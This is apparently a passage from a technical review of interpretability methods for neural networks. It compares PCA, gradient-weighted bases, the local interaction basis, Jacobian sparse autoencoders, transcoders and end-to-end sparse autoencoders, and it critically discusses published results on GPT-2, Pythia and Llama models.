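The writing vector (0.8, 0.2) gives the best linear guess at the activation from the sum alone. It gives $x_1$ more weight because $x_1$ varies more, so a large sum is usually due to a large $x_1$. Any writing vector whose coordinates add up to 1 would also keep the output, including (0.5, 0.5), which lies along the reading direction (1, 1). But the mean squared reconstruction error is 1.6 with (0.8, 0.2) and 2.5 with (0.5, 0.5). The difference matters if anything else downstream reads the activation. For a later neuron that reads only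 $x_1$, the mean squared error would be 0.8 with the first vector and 1.25 with the second, and likewise for $x_2$. Writing towards typical activations should also help keep the network out of unfamiliar regions, where gradients are unreliable.

The reading vector determines which inputs make a unit large, and the writing vector determines what the unit then contributes. Comparing a unit's writing vector with a principal component could make the unit and the component look similar even if they respond to quite different inputs.

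Some methods for compressing language models use simplified versions of this basis. *IMPACT* (2025) keeps the leading eigenvectors of an activation covariance weighted by mean squared gradients. *LaMoC* (2026) uses an adjustable setting to interpolate between a gradient-weighted matrix and the plain one, and gives each coordinate a single gradient weight. Using one weight per coordinate takes little compute, but it discards the off-diagonal entries of $M$. In the example just given, both coordinates would get a weight of 1, so the method would return the first principal component.

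Even with the full matrix, $L(P)$ depends only on which information the kept units preserve together. Replacing ten units with ten linearly independent mixtures of them leaves $P$ unchanged. The eigenvectors are convenient because the first is the best single unit, the first two are the best pair, and so on, but this doesn't make each one a separate part of the computation. PCA has the same weakness. The local interaction basis of Bushnaq and colleagues, roughly a layer-by-layer version of this construction, is meant to address this weakness by using directions that should interact sparsely with the next layer.

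### The same formula in control theory

Control engineers have used this construction since Moore introduced balanced truncation for linear systems. In such a system, inputs change a state, and the state determines the outputs. One matrix, the controllability Gramian, is large along directions in which inputs easily move the state. Another, the observability Gramian, is large along directions that strongly affect later outputs. Balanced truncation changes coordinates until the two matrices are equal and diagonal, then drops the coordinates with small diagonal entries.

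Otto and colleagues show that the resemblance is exact as far as the algebra goes. If we change coordinates by $x = T\tilde x$, the two matrices become

$$S = T\tilde S T^\top, \qquad M = T^{-\top}\tilde M T^{-1},$$

which is how the two Gramians transform. Putting $S$ in place of the first Gramian and $M$ in place of the second therefore gives the projection derived above. In a network, the earlier layers take the part of the inputs and the later layers the part of the outputs. The main difference is that a linear system has the same Jacobian everywhere. $G$ is then constant, and averaging it separately from $x$ loses nothing.

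Their experiments include a simulated jet of fluid with 100,000 state variables, which they compressed to 40. PCA reconstructed the state best at nearly all times, but the model built on it failed to predict how a small upstream disturbance grows. The balanced model captured the early growth, although its forecasts were accurate only for a short time. This shows that the method can find a low-variance direction with a large later effect in a physical system, though fluid flows with this kind of instability are a favourable test case.

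### Averaging activations and gradients separately

In a nonlinear network, multiplying the average variance by the average squared gradient can badly misestimate a unit's effect. Suppose a unit is +10 or −10 on one input in a hundred and zero otherwise, so that its variance is 1. Suppose also that its squared gradient is 100 on one input in a hundred and zero otherwise, so that its mean is 1. Multiplying the two averages gives an effect of 1, but the true average is 100 if the large values and large gradients fall on the same inputs, and zero if they never coincide. This case is plausible because SAEs are designed to find units that are zero on most inputs.

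The shortcut has some theoretical support. For Gaussian activations, Otto and colleagues prove that $L(P)$, with $M$ built from ordinary squared output changes, is an upper bound on the mean squared error in the output. The bound holds even when gradients vary with the activations, provided one predicts the output by averaging over the discarded part instead of setting it to zero. *Balanced Active Subspaces for Optimal Control via Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses the same bound to simplify control problems. Otto and colleagues expect similar bounds for many other distributions. But activations made of sparse features are far from Gaussian, so the bound offers limited support for the shortcut here.

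Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, tried to measure the dependence between activations and gradients directly. Their score for each layer is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert\Sigma_{xg}\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma_{xx}\rVert\,\lVert\Sigma_{gg}\rVert}},$$

where $\Sigma_{xg}$ is the covariance between activations and loss gradients, and the other two are their own covariances. On Mistral-7B, an open language model, they compared PCA compression with a gradient-aware method of their own. The gain from using gradients correlated with $\rho$ across layers at 0.73, and in the layers with the lowest scores the two methods did about equally well. With half the rank removed throughout, accuracy on factual questions from the LAMA benchmark was 42.8% for PCA and 50.4% for their method, against 54.1% for the original model.

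These results suggest that using gradients can preserve information that variance alone would discard, but they are weak evidence about separate averaging. Separate averaging assumes that the squares of $x$ and $g$ are uncorrelated, whereas $\rho$ measures the correlation between $x$ and $g$ themselves. If the signs in the sparse example are random, $\rho$ is zero no matter how often large values and large gradients coincide. The mathematics of the method is also doubtful, because it ranks directions by an eigenvalue problem whose left side, $\Sigma_{xg}\Sigma_{gg}\Sigma_{xg}^\top$, vanishes when activations and gradients are uncorrelated, even though $L(P)$ still ranks directions in that case.

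*Complete-SVD* (Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption to compress weight matrices. Optimisation researchers call it the Kronecker-factored approximation. The paper also introduces a method that makes $M$ easier to compute. The method sends a random combination of output changes backwards from all positions in a single pass, instead of handling each affected prediction separately. Each position gets a random sign so that the unwanted cross terms cancel on average. With 64 such passes on each of 256 text sequences, redrawing the random numbers hardly changed the compressed model's performance.

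### The top principal components of GPT-2 and Mistral

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports perhaps the most striking figures against choosing a basis by variance. Salfati projected GPT-2's residual stream onto its leading principal components at blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss.

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Loss increase |
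|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |

Salfati kept only the top eight components, which hold 95% of the variance, and the resulting model was close to useless. This shows that the eight components are insufficient, but they may still be important, because the damage came from removing the other 760 directions. Testing the importance of the top eight would require removing them and keeping the rest.

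The result is less surprising given that two of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance after block 3. The share of variance kept is therefore as misleading here as it was for the SAE with one dominant component.

In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the top 128 principal components of block 15 with the 128 directions that best predict the output of the final block, and found an overlap of 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions in a space of 4,096 would overlap by about 3%, so the two sets are almost unrelated. But the predictive directions come from canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in one set of variables that correlate most strongly with another set. It uses no gradients and ignores variance by design. It also predicts the final residual stream, not the next token. A direction could therefore rank high because no later layer uses or changes it, since it would then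 reach the end of the stream intact and be perfectly predictable.

A third measurement in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Salfati added a little noise along each principal component of GPT-2 and recorded the change in the next token's log-probability. Averaged over tokens, the sensitivity was roughly the same in all 768 directions. Salfati defines importance as variance times sensitivity. If sensitivity is uniform and variance is concentrated, importance is concentrated too, so Salfati's conclusion that it must be spread broadly, with no direction safe to discard, doesn't follow. Ranking the components by importance would give the same order as PCA, and by $L(P)$, the top eight would then keep about 95% of the effect.

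A perplexity of 3,441 could be consistent with that if 5% of a very large effect is still enough to ruin the predictions. But in the table, discarding 5% of the variance raises the loss less than four times as much as discarding 0.1%, rather than the fifty times expected if loss rose in proportion to discarded variance. Either low-variance directions have more effect for their variance than the noise test suggests, or the removals are far too large for a formula based on small changes. The second explanation is surely part of it, since the loss can't keep rising in proportion once the predictions are already very poor.

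Uniform sensitivity also doesn't make PCA the best basis. In the two-coordinate example, the sensitivity along both principal components is 1, but PCA keeps 80% of the output while a better unit keeps all of it. Measuring one component at a time gives only the diagonal of $M$ and misses combinations of components that later layers use together. The average over tokens may also look uniform only because each input is sensitive to a different small set of directions.

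### Large activations with large gradients

*Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that activation size and gradient-based importance often go together. The paper studies Qwen1.5-MoE, which divides its MLPs into many small "experts" and uses only a few for each token. It scores all 1.35 million coordinates inside the experts by the squared gradients of the weights attached to each one. The twelve highest-scoring coordinates had activations between 7 and 450 times the median. Setting those twelve to zero cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.9% to 0.8%, while average accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%.

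The masking shows, without relying on gradients, that some of the largest activations in this model matter a great deal. The correlation is partly built in. The gradient of an outgoing weight is the activation multiplied by a gradient from later in the network, so a coordinate with large activations tends to get a high score. In this respect the score is more like the product of variance and gradient than like $M$. Twelve extreme coordinates are also weak evidence about the ordering of the other million or so.

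Chung and Du (2026), in *PocketRL*, found a similar pattern while looking for a way to train models with less memory. They projected each layer's weight gradient onto 128 directions fitted to the layer's input activations. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this kept about 45% of the squared gradient, compared with 7% for random directions. This result is also partly true by construction, because a weight gradient is a sum of activations, each multiplied by a gradient. Even if the gradients were unrelated to the activations, directions that capture much of the activations would capture much of the sum. The 45% figure therefore doesn't show that later layers are more sensitive along high-variance directions.

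Kalle and colleagues made a more direct comparison by compressing Llama 2-7B (original perplexity 5.5) using activation statistics alone, gradient statistics alone, or both.

| Share of parameters kept | Gradients only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21.8 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 70% | 81.9 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| 60% | 290.0 | 17.3 | 13.3 |

Most of the benefit clearly comes from activation statistics. Adding gradients removes roughly a quarter of the remaining loss increase at each of these levels, a worthwhile gain but far short of the reversal in the four-direction example. Gradients alone do badly, as expected if they use capacity on directions like D.

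The comparison probably understates the difference from PCA. The activations-only version minimises the error after the layer's own weight matrix, so it already accounts for one step of later computation. The comparison also measures how well a compressed model performs, and two bases could perform about equally well while consisting of different units.

The results also depend on which effect $M$ measures. Kalle and colleagues compared a matrix that weights all logit changes equally with one based on the KL divergence, computing both on Wikipedia text. At 70% of the parameters, the KL version of Llama 3-8B had a slightly lower perplexity on Wikipedia (16.0 against 16.8) and a slightly higher average accuracy on question-answering tests. Its perplexity was much higher (172.7 against 123.7) on the Penn Treebank, an older, mostly newspaper collection. The KL divergence gives most weight to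 tokens to which the model assigns high probability in the texts used to compute $M$, so directions that matter mainly for other kinds of text can rank low.

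## Building a basis from the interactions between neighbouring layers

Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the connections between layers to find directions that are separate pieces of the computation. If a network contains several fairly independent mechanisms, each one should affect only a few directions in the next layer when the activations are written in the right basis. The local interaction basis (LIB) is their attempt to find such a basis.

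### The procedure

The method works backwards from the output, because the units at each layer depend on the units of the layer after it.

1. At the last layer, centre the activations and rotate them onto their principal components, without rescaling.
2. Move back one layer. Centre the activations there, rotate them onto their principal components, drop directions with practically no variance, and whiten the rest.
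3. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's finished units with respect to these whitened coordinates.
4. Stack the Jacobians of all inputs into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors, which are the eigenvectors of the average of $J^\top J$. Rotate the whitened activations onto them.
5. Drop the directions with singular values near zero, and multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value.
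6. Repeat from step 2 until the first layer.

At every layer except the last, the whole transformation is

$$\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2}\,V\,D^{-1/2}\,U\,H f.$$

From right to left, $H$ subtracts the mean, $U$ rotates onto the principal components, $D^{-1/2}$ divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, $V$ rotates onto the singular vectors, and $\Lambda^{1/2}$ multiplies by the singular values.

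Take the earlier example of two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1 and the output $x_1 + x_2$. Whitening gives the coordinates $x_1/2$ and $x_2$. The derivatives of the output with respect to these are 2 and 1, so there is one nonzero singular value, $\sqrt5$, with direction $(2,1)/\sqrt5$. Rotating and rescaling gives

$$\sqrt5\cdot\frac{2\,(x_1/2) + x_2}{\sqrt5} = x_1 + x_2.$$

The method returns a single unit equal to the output and drops the other direction.

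Steps 2 to 4 repeat the variance-times-sensitivity construction, with the next layer's units as the effect to preserve. The rescaling in step 5 carries information about the rest of the network backwards. A unit with a large singular value becomes a long coordinate, so changes in it count for more when the method reaches the layer before. If no directions are dropped, the sensitivity matrices in the original coordinates obey

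$$M_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[J_\ell^\top M_{\ell+1} J_\ell\big],$$

which is the backward recursion for the pullback Fisher metric with an average taken at every layer. Unlike a plain next-layer measure, LIB therefore weights the next layer's directions by their own later effect. It still weights all directions of the last layer equally, since the recursion starts there from the identity matrix and not from the KL divergence.

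In a purely linear network, the rotation would connect each unit to exactly one unit in the next layer, provided the singular values are all different. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian changes from input to input, but the same rotation has to be used for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues call the singular vectors of the stacked matrix a guess at the best compromise, but have not proved that these vectors give the sparsest interactions.

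They also tried a global interaction basis, which replaces the next layer in step 3 with the final layer. By the recursion above, the two versions differ mainly in whether they average at every layer or only once at the end, so they should give similar results. On one small model, keeping the model's accuracy took 131 connections across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP with the global version, and 133 and 82 with the local version. They used the local version for the main experiments because it takes less computation.

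The method requires each layer to be a function of the one before, so for transformers, one long vector holds the residual stream together with the attention and MLP activations. Layer normalisation divides every coordinate by the same number, which would connect every unit to every other, so Bushnaq and colleagues made that number a separate unit. Attention also lets an activation affect later positions. Computing the derivatives for all pairs of positions takes a lot of computation, so they combined the later positions with random signs, much as Kalle and colleagues did for compression. On GPT-2 small, they used 51 million tokens for the PCA step and 512,000 for the Jacobians, which took about 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor or the equivalent.

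### Interaction graphs and edge ablation

To see how the units interact, Bushnaq and colleagues drew a graph with one node per unit and an edge between each pair of units in neighbouring layers. The size of an edge comes from integrated gradients, a method that averages a derivative along a path instead of taking it at one point. If $F_i$ computes unit $i$ of the next layer from the current layer's units $f$, the contribution of unit $j$ on one input is

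$$A_{ij} = f_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z=\alpha f} d\alpha.$$

The path runs from zero to the actual activation. They wrote the network so that zero input gives zero output, so the contributions to unit $i$ add up exactly to its value. In the MLPs they skipped the integral and used the derivative at the actual activation, which is exact for ReLU and approximately right for the smoother function in GPT-2. The edge size is the root mean square of the contributions over the data.

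Each edge in this graph is only an estimate, which the edge-ablation test checks by intervention. To remove the edge from unit $j$ to unit $i$, one computes the next layer with unit $j$ set to zero but keeps only the resulting value of unit $i$. All the other units in that layer get their usual values, and the rest of the network runs from there. The test removes edges in order of size, smallest first, to find how few can remain before performance falls below a chosen level. A basis with sparser interactions needs fewer edges, but a basis could also need fewer because its edge sizes predict importance better, so that fewer important edges are removed early.

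### Results against PCA

The first test was on five small transformers, trained from different random seeds to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. All five answered every question correctly. Networks trained on this task tend to represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine those waves, so a well-chosen unit should mostly contain a single frequency.

LIB excluded some units that later computation ignores. Bushnaq and colleagues inspected the top 25 units between the attention layer and the MLP in each model, and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They report about 14 such units for PCA (their list contains 15) and 3 for LIB. This confirms that choosing units by variance in trained networks can pick out information that the next layer doesn't use, although about nine in ten of the PCA units they inspected showed no sign of this.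 LIB's advantage is also partly built into the method, because LIB orders units by their effect on the next layer. PCA gave many more irrelevant units just before the output projection, but one could run PCA after the projection instead.

LIB produced more units dominated by a single frequency than PCA in only one of the five models. Among the top ten units in each layer, the total number with at least 90% of their variance in one frequency was 14, 13, 18, 16 and 13 for LIB across the five models, and 16, 13, 18, 16 and 5 for PCA. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. An algorithm for grouping the units into modules separated the frequencies fairly well in one hand-picked model and less clearly in the others.

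LIB did better on small image classifiers, where it needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers in all five models. The classifiers had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and reached 46.6% to 48.4% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, not far above the 41% of a linear classifier on the pixels. In the most closely examined model, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

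LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. In the final layer, this direction had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random animal and a random vehicle in the right order) of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the model's full output. The true category explained only 54% of the variance along the direction, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the rest was noise. They replaced the direction's value on each picture with the average for its true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

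Some increase was likely because the replacement gives the model part of the answer, but the size of the increase suggests that it corrected nearly all the category errors and disrupted little else. The model gets the category right on 88.2% of pictures, so its accuracy on those pictures is about 54%, and the replacement raised accuracy on all pictures to roughly that level. This is good evidence that later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, though it comes from a weak classifier for which that distinction is a large part of the task.

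LIB gave disappointing results on GPT-2 small. A token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four LIB units in the middle of the model, and PCA found much the same units. Most of the other LIB units had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither description fitted the inputs on which it was moderately active.

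The interactions also remained dense. In both bases, 80% to 95% of the edges at a layer could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1, but this still left a very large number of edges between hundreds of units. LIB did slightly better in most MLPs and in some early attention layers. Its advantage was more consistent on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories, for which the researchers could use more data. They doubted that a similar improvement on GPT-2 would make the graph readable.

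Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the mistake was assuming a basis with no more units than dimensions. If a language model stores thousands of features in 768 dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own unit. This explanation fits their impression that SAE latents are easier to interpret than LIB units, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. It also used little data for the Jacobians and applied the same rotation to every input, though the Jacobians may differ greatly between inputs. A dictionary would relax both the limit on the number of units and the need to use the same ones on every input, so success with a dictionary wouldn't show which constraint had caused the problem.

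### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the aim of sparse interactions and changed the basis to a pair of dictionaries. They trained one TopK SAE on the input $x$ of an MLP and another on its output $y$, and added a penalty on the derivatives between them:

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|.$$

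Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the strengths of the input and output latents, MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error, and $k$ is the number of latents that each SAE keeps active. With $\lambda = 0$, these are two ordinary local SAEs.

With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full set of derivatives would have about a trillion entries. But only $k$ latents are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ entries per token can differ from zero. For the simple MLPs in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, Farnik and colleagues obtain these entries directly from the weights:

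$$J = \big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}W_2\big)\;\phi'(z)\;\big(W_1W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big).$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's own two weight matrices, $\phi'(z)$ holds the slopes of its activation function, and the SAE matrices keep only the active latents. Training a pair of these SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, against 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds only about 6 minutes to the time needed to train two.

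The penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. On Pythia-410M, a weight of about $\lambda = 0.5$ made the interactions much sparser and increased the loss only slightly more than ordinary SAEs did. Stronger penalties made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well another language model can use a written label to predict where a latent is active, stayed about the same. In one strongly connected pair, both latents were active on words like "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t".

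A penalty on absolute values can fall without making the derivatives sparser if they all shrink by the same factor. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing different norms of the Jacobian. Most of the change was in the many small entries rather than the few largest, as expected if the interactions became sparser. They also repeated the training on networks with random weights. Even with ordinary SAEs, the derivatives were sparser in the trained networks than in the random ones, and the penalty increased sparsity more in the trained networks. This control is useful because earlier work had found that SAE latents get similar interpretability scores on trained and random networks. The sparse connections seem to reflect something the network learned.

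For most pairs of active latents, the derivative also describes large changes accurately. Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an input latent, whose typical strength was about 2.5, and in 97.7% of pairs the output latent changed almost exactly as much as the derivative predicted. In a related check, the relation between the two latents was a straight line in 88% of pairs. Activation plateaus, which spoil predictions over many layers, may have little effect here because the change crosses only one MLP.

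However, the Jacobian penalty doesn't favour latents that matter downstream. If anything, it favours input latents that affect nothing, because their derivatives are zero and add nothing to the penalty. The latents in the dictionary still depend on squared error, as in any local SAE, and the penalty helps choose among dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well. LIB, by contrast, drops units with no downstream effect and gives more weight to units with a large effect.

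The method also covers only a single MLP at a time. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely SAE latents interact, extends it to the whole MLP block, including the normalisation before the MLP and the residual connection around it. Normalisation caused the same difficulty as in LIB, because it makes every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate. *SCALAR* fine-tunes the model so that a function acting on each coordinate separately can replace the normalisation, so the resulting SAEs describe a slightly different model from the original.

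### Transcoders

A transcoder uses downstream information more directly, by changing what the dictionary has to reconstruct. It reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, through a wide layer in which few latents are active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained it with

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1,$$

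where $z$ contains the strengths of the latents and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. If the MLP ignores some direction of $x$, this objective gives the transcoder no reason to represent it, however much it varies. The squared error at the output, though, still favours whatever varies most there.

Transcoders were mainly meant to make connections easier to trace. The derivative of one SAE latent with respect to an earlier one usually depends on the input, because the MLP between them is nonlinear. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of an earlier latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ is

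$$z_i(x)\;\big(d_i\cdot e_j\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes to the residual stream and $e_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ reads from it. Only the first factor depends on the input. The second comes from the weights and stays fixed, so one can list everything that could activate a latent without finding examples of each. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent. The fixed factors also show whether English surnames would do the same.

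This works for the direct route through the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues have a similar formula for routes through attention, but it takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why one token attends to another.

They tested the method by trying to infer what latents in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any of the text that activates them. In one case, the connections led back to latents for surnames, years, opening brackets and semicolons. They guessed that the latent was active on semicolons between academic citations, and the activating text confirmed this. They also studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the relevant MLP's contribution, while recovering as much with neurons took many more of them. But adding the 24th latent made the result sharply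 worse, and the full transcoder did not match the original model.

In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged about as many transcoder latents interpretable (41 of 50) as latents from an SAE trained on the MLP's input (38 of 50). In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders increased the loss no more than SAEs trained on the MLP's output did with the same number of active latents. However, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

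Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer difference after adding a linear shortcut from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

They compared these skip transcoders with SAEs on MLP outputs. The label scores below show how often a language model, given a latent's label, correctly judged whether highlighted words activate that latent.

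| Model | Active latents | Label score, SAE | Label score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

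On Pythia-160M, plain transcoders, which lack the shortcut, had label scores almost as high as skip transcoders, but they increased the loss by 1.23% and 1.46%, more than the SAEs did. Part of the skip transcoder's accuracy therefore comes from a dense matrix that isn't made of sparse latents, and Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of that matrix for later work. Label scores also don't measure downstream effect.

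None of these comparisons can show whether a dictionary found the units that the network uses, because nobody knows what those units are in an ordinary model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model in which these units are known. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active may contribute to the output at any position. They trained it on children's stories, and its neurons had label scores of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model with the same loss. They then gave an SAE and a transcoder the right dictionary size and number of active latents, and measured how closely the learned directions matched the directions that the neurons write.

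The average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and the closest learned one was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. In this model's 256 dimensions, 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24. The SAE still explained about 96% of the output's variance, even though its directions were largely wrong. This is strong evidence against relying on reconstruction alone, because the MLP's output is exactly the kind of sparse sum that an SAE is designed to decompose, and the SAE could have learned the correct dictionary.

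The comparison favours the transcoder because it has almost the same form as the MLP it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues tried other numbers of active latents and other selection rules, so that the forms no longer matched exactly, and the transcoder still scored at least 1.5 times as high. But each version remained a wide layer with sparse activity, like the MLP. The test shows that a transcoder can recover sparse units where an MLP has them, but not whether an ordinary MLP has them. The model tested also has only five layers.

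Researchers now use transcoders on larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces computations in the Qwen-3 models with transcoders of 163,840 latents per layer. It also describes cross-layer transcoders, which read the input of one MLP and help to predict the outputs of all later MLPs. Their training target extends further downstream than one component, but it still consists of activations rather than the model's prediction.

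A transcoder latent represents a piece of computation inside the MLP, while a Jacobian SAE shows which input latents an output latent depends on. Farnik and colleagues think the two methods answer different questions and currently see no meaningful way to compare them numerically.

### Changes in which latents are active

Derivatives between latents describe the effect of a change only while the same latents stay active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how often they do. In a TopK SAE, the $k$th highest score acts as a cutoff. If a small change lifts a latent's score just over the cutoff, the latent's strength jumps from zero to about the cutoff. The usual interaction graph predicts no change for this latent, because it was inactive when the derivatives were taken.

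Li studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, each pair covering the residual stream at one layer and the next. Setting a single latent in the first SAE to zero changed which latents were active in the second in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the latent by a tenth did so in 19% to 25% of cases. When the set of active latents changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in latent strengths.

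This is compatible with the 97.7% that Farnik and colleagues found, because they counted pairs of latents. With 32 active output latents, a failure rate of 2.3% per pair amounts to about 0.7 failures for each input latent they changed. They traced most of the failures to latents near a jump. They also looked only at output latents that were already active, so they could not detect others becoming active. The training penalty on the Jacobian misses these too, since the Jacobian has no entries for inactive latents.

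The usual graph therefore predicts the new strengths badly. On one pair from Pythia-70M, its median error was 0.739 times the size of the true change, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li's margin graph uses the same derivatives but adds the predicted change to the score of every latent, active or not, and then selects the top $k$ again. This reduced the error to 0.121, so the derivatives were mostly accurate and the large error came from holding the selection fixed. The advantage disappeared on this pair when Li removed all 16 active latents at once. For a typical number of interventions, rerunning the model was also faster and gave exact results.

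On the same model and layers, the usual graph had a median error of 0.794 with TopK SAEs and 0.075 with ReLU SAEs. ReLU SAEs keep every positive score, so a latent that becomes active starts from zero and grows gradually. Transcoders with a TopK rule, such as those of Paulo and colleagues, have the same kind of jump as TopK SAEs, though Li did not test them. For these transcoders, the fixed factor $d_i\cdot e_j$ still gives the direct effect on a latent's score, but finding out whether the latent becomes active requires repeating the TopK selection.

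Selection also makes graphs from different training runs look less alike than they are. Li expressed the latents of one SAE as sparse combinations of the latents of another, trained on the same model from a different random seed. This reproduced 85% of the first SAE's graph (measured by squared size) using all of the second SAE's latents, but only 47% using just its active ones. Most of the missing part was on latents just below the cutoff. An edge that appears in only one of two graphs may therefore reflect a near tie between latents.

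The margin graph was worse than the usual graph at predicting the model's behaviour. Li put each graph's predicted strengths back into Pythia-70M and measured the model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When latents enter and leave, the change they together represent is typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the model's activation. A change in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels this excess, but the test left that part out.

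The newly active latents accounted for only about 8% of the effect on verb agreement, so much of the switching between latents comes from how the SAE describes the activations and has little effect on the model's output. Each SAE in a pair learned only to reconstruct its own layer, and this training does not require a small change in the model to remain small when expressed in latents.

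## Training a sparse dictionary on the model's output

Transcoders and Jacobian SAEs use information from later in the network, but they still learn to reproduce activations. An end-to-end SAE is trained to match the model's prediction instead. Braun and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and tested it mainly on GPT-2 small. They found that end-to-end SAEs preserved the model's predictions with far fewer active latents than local SAEs needed, and that an SAE trained only to match the prediction can change how the later layers compute it.

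### The training procedure and three losses

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a local one, and only the training differs. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Run some text through the original model. Keep the activations $a$ at the chosen layer and the final predictions $y$.
2. Pass $a$ through the SAE to get the latent strengths $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat a$.
3. Put $\hat a$ in place of $a$ and run the remaining layers, which gives new predictions $\hat y$.
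4. Compute the KL divergence between the two predictions and add the penalty on the latents' total strength.
5. Carry the gradient of this loss back through the later layers to the SAE, and update only the SAE's weights.

The model stays frozen, so the SAE has to fit the model as it is. According to Braun and colleagues, an earlier method that trained a similar codebook end to end performed adequately only when the model's parameters were trained too.

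They compared the usual local loss with two new ones:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\lVert z\rVert_1$$

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\lVert z\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\big\lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\big\rVert_2^2$$

The SAE is at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers. At a later layer $k$, $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation and $\hat a^{(k)}$ is the activation when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation at layer $\ell$. We call an SAE trained with $L_{\text{e2e}}$ output-only, and we call the extra term in $L_{\text{e2e+ds}}$, which is weighted by the constant $\beta$, the downstream term.

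For small reconstruction errors, the output-only loss is effectively the local loss with the identity matrix replaced by the pullback Fisher metric $G$. Unlike the gradient-weighted bases, it uses each input's own response instead of an average over inputs, and it includes effects on later positions. Because it runs the model on the actual reconstruction, it also includes the jump in the output when an error is large enough to move the activation off a plateau.

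The downstream term is there because many different activations can lead to the same prediction. Braun and colleagues worried that an SAE might learn a direction that relies on a later-layer transformation that the model normally doesn't use, or uses for another purpose. Keeping the later activations close to the originals makes this less likely.

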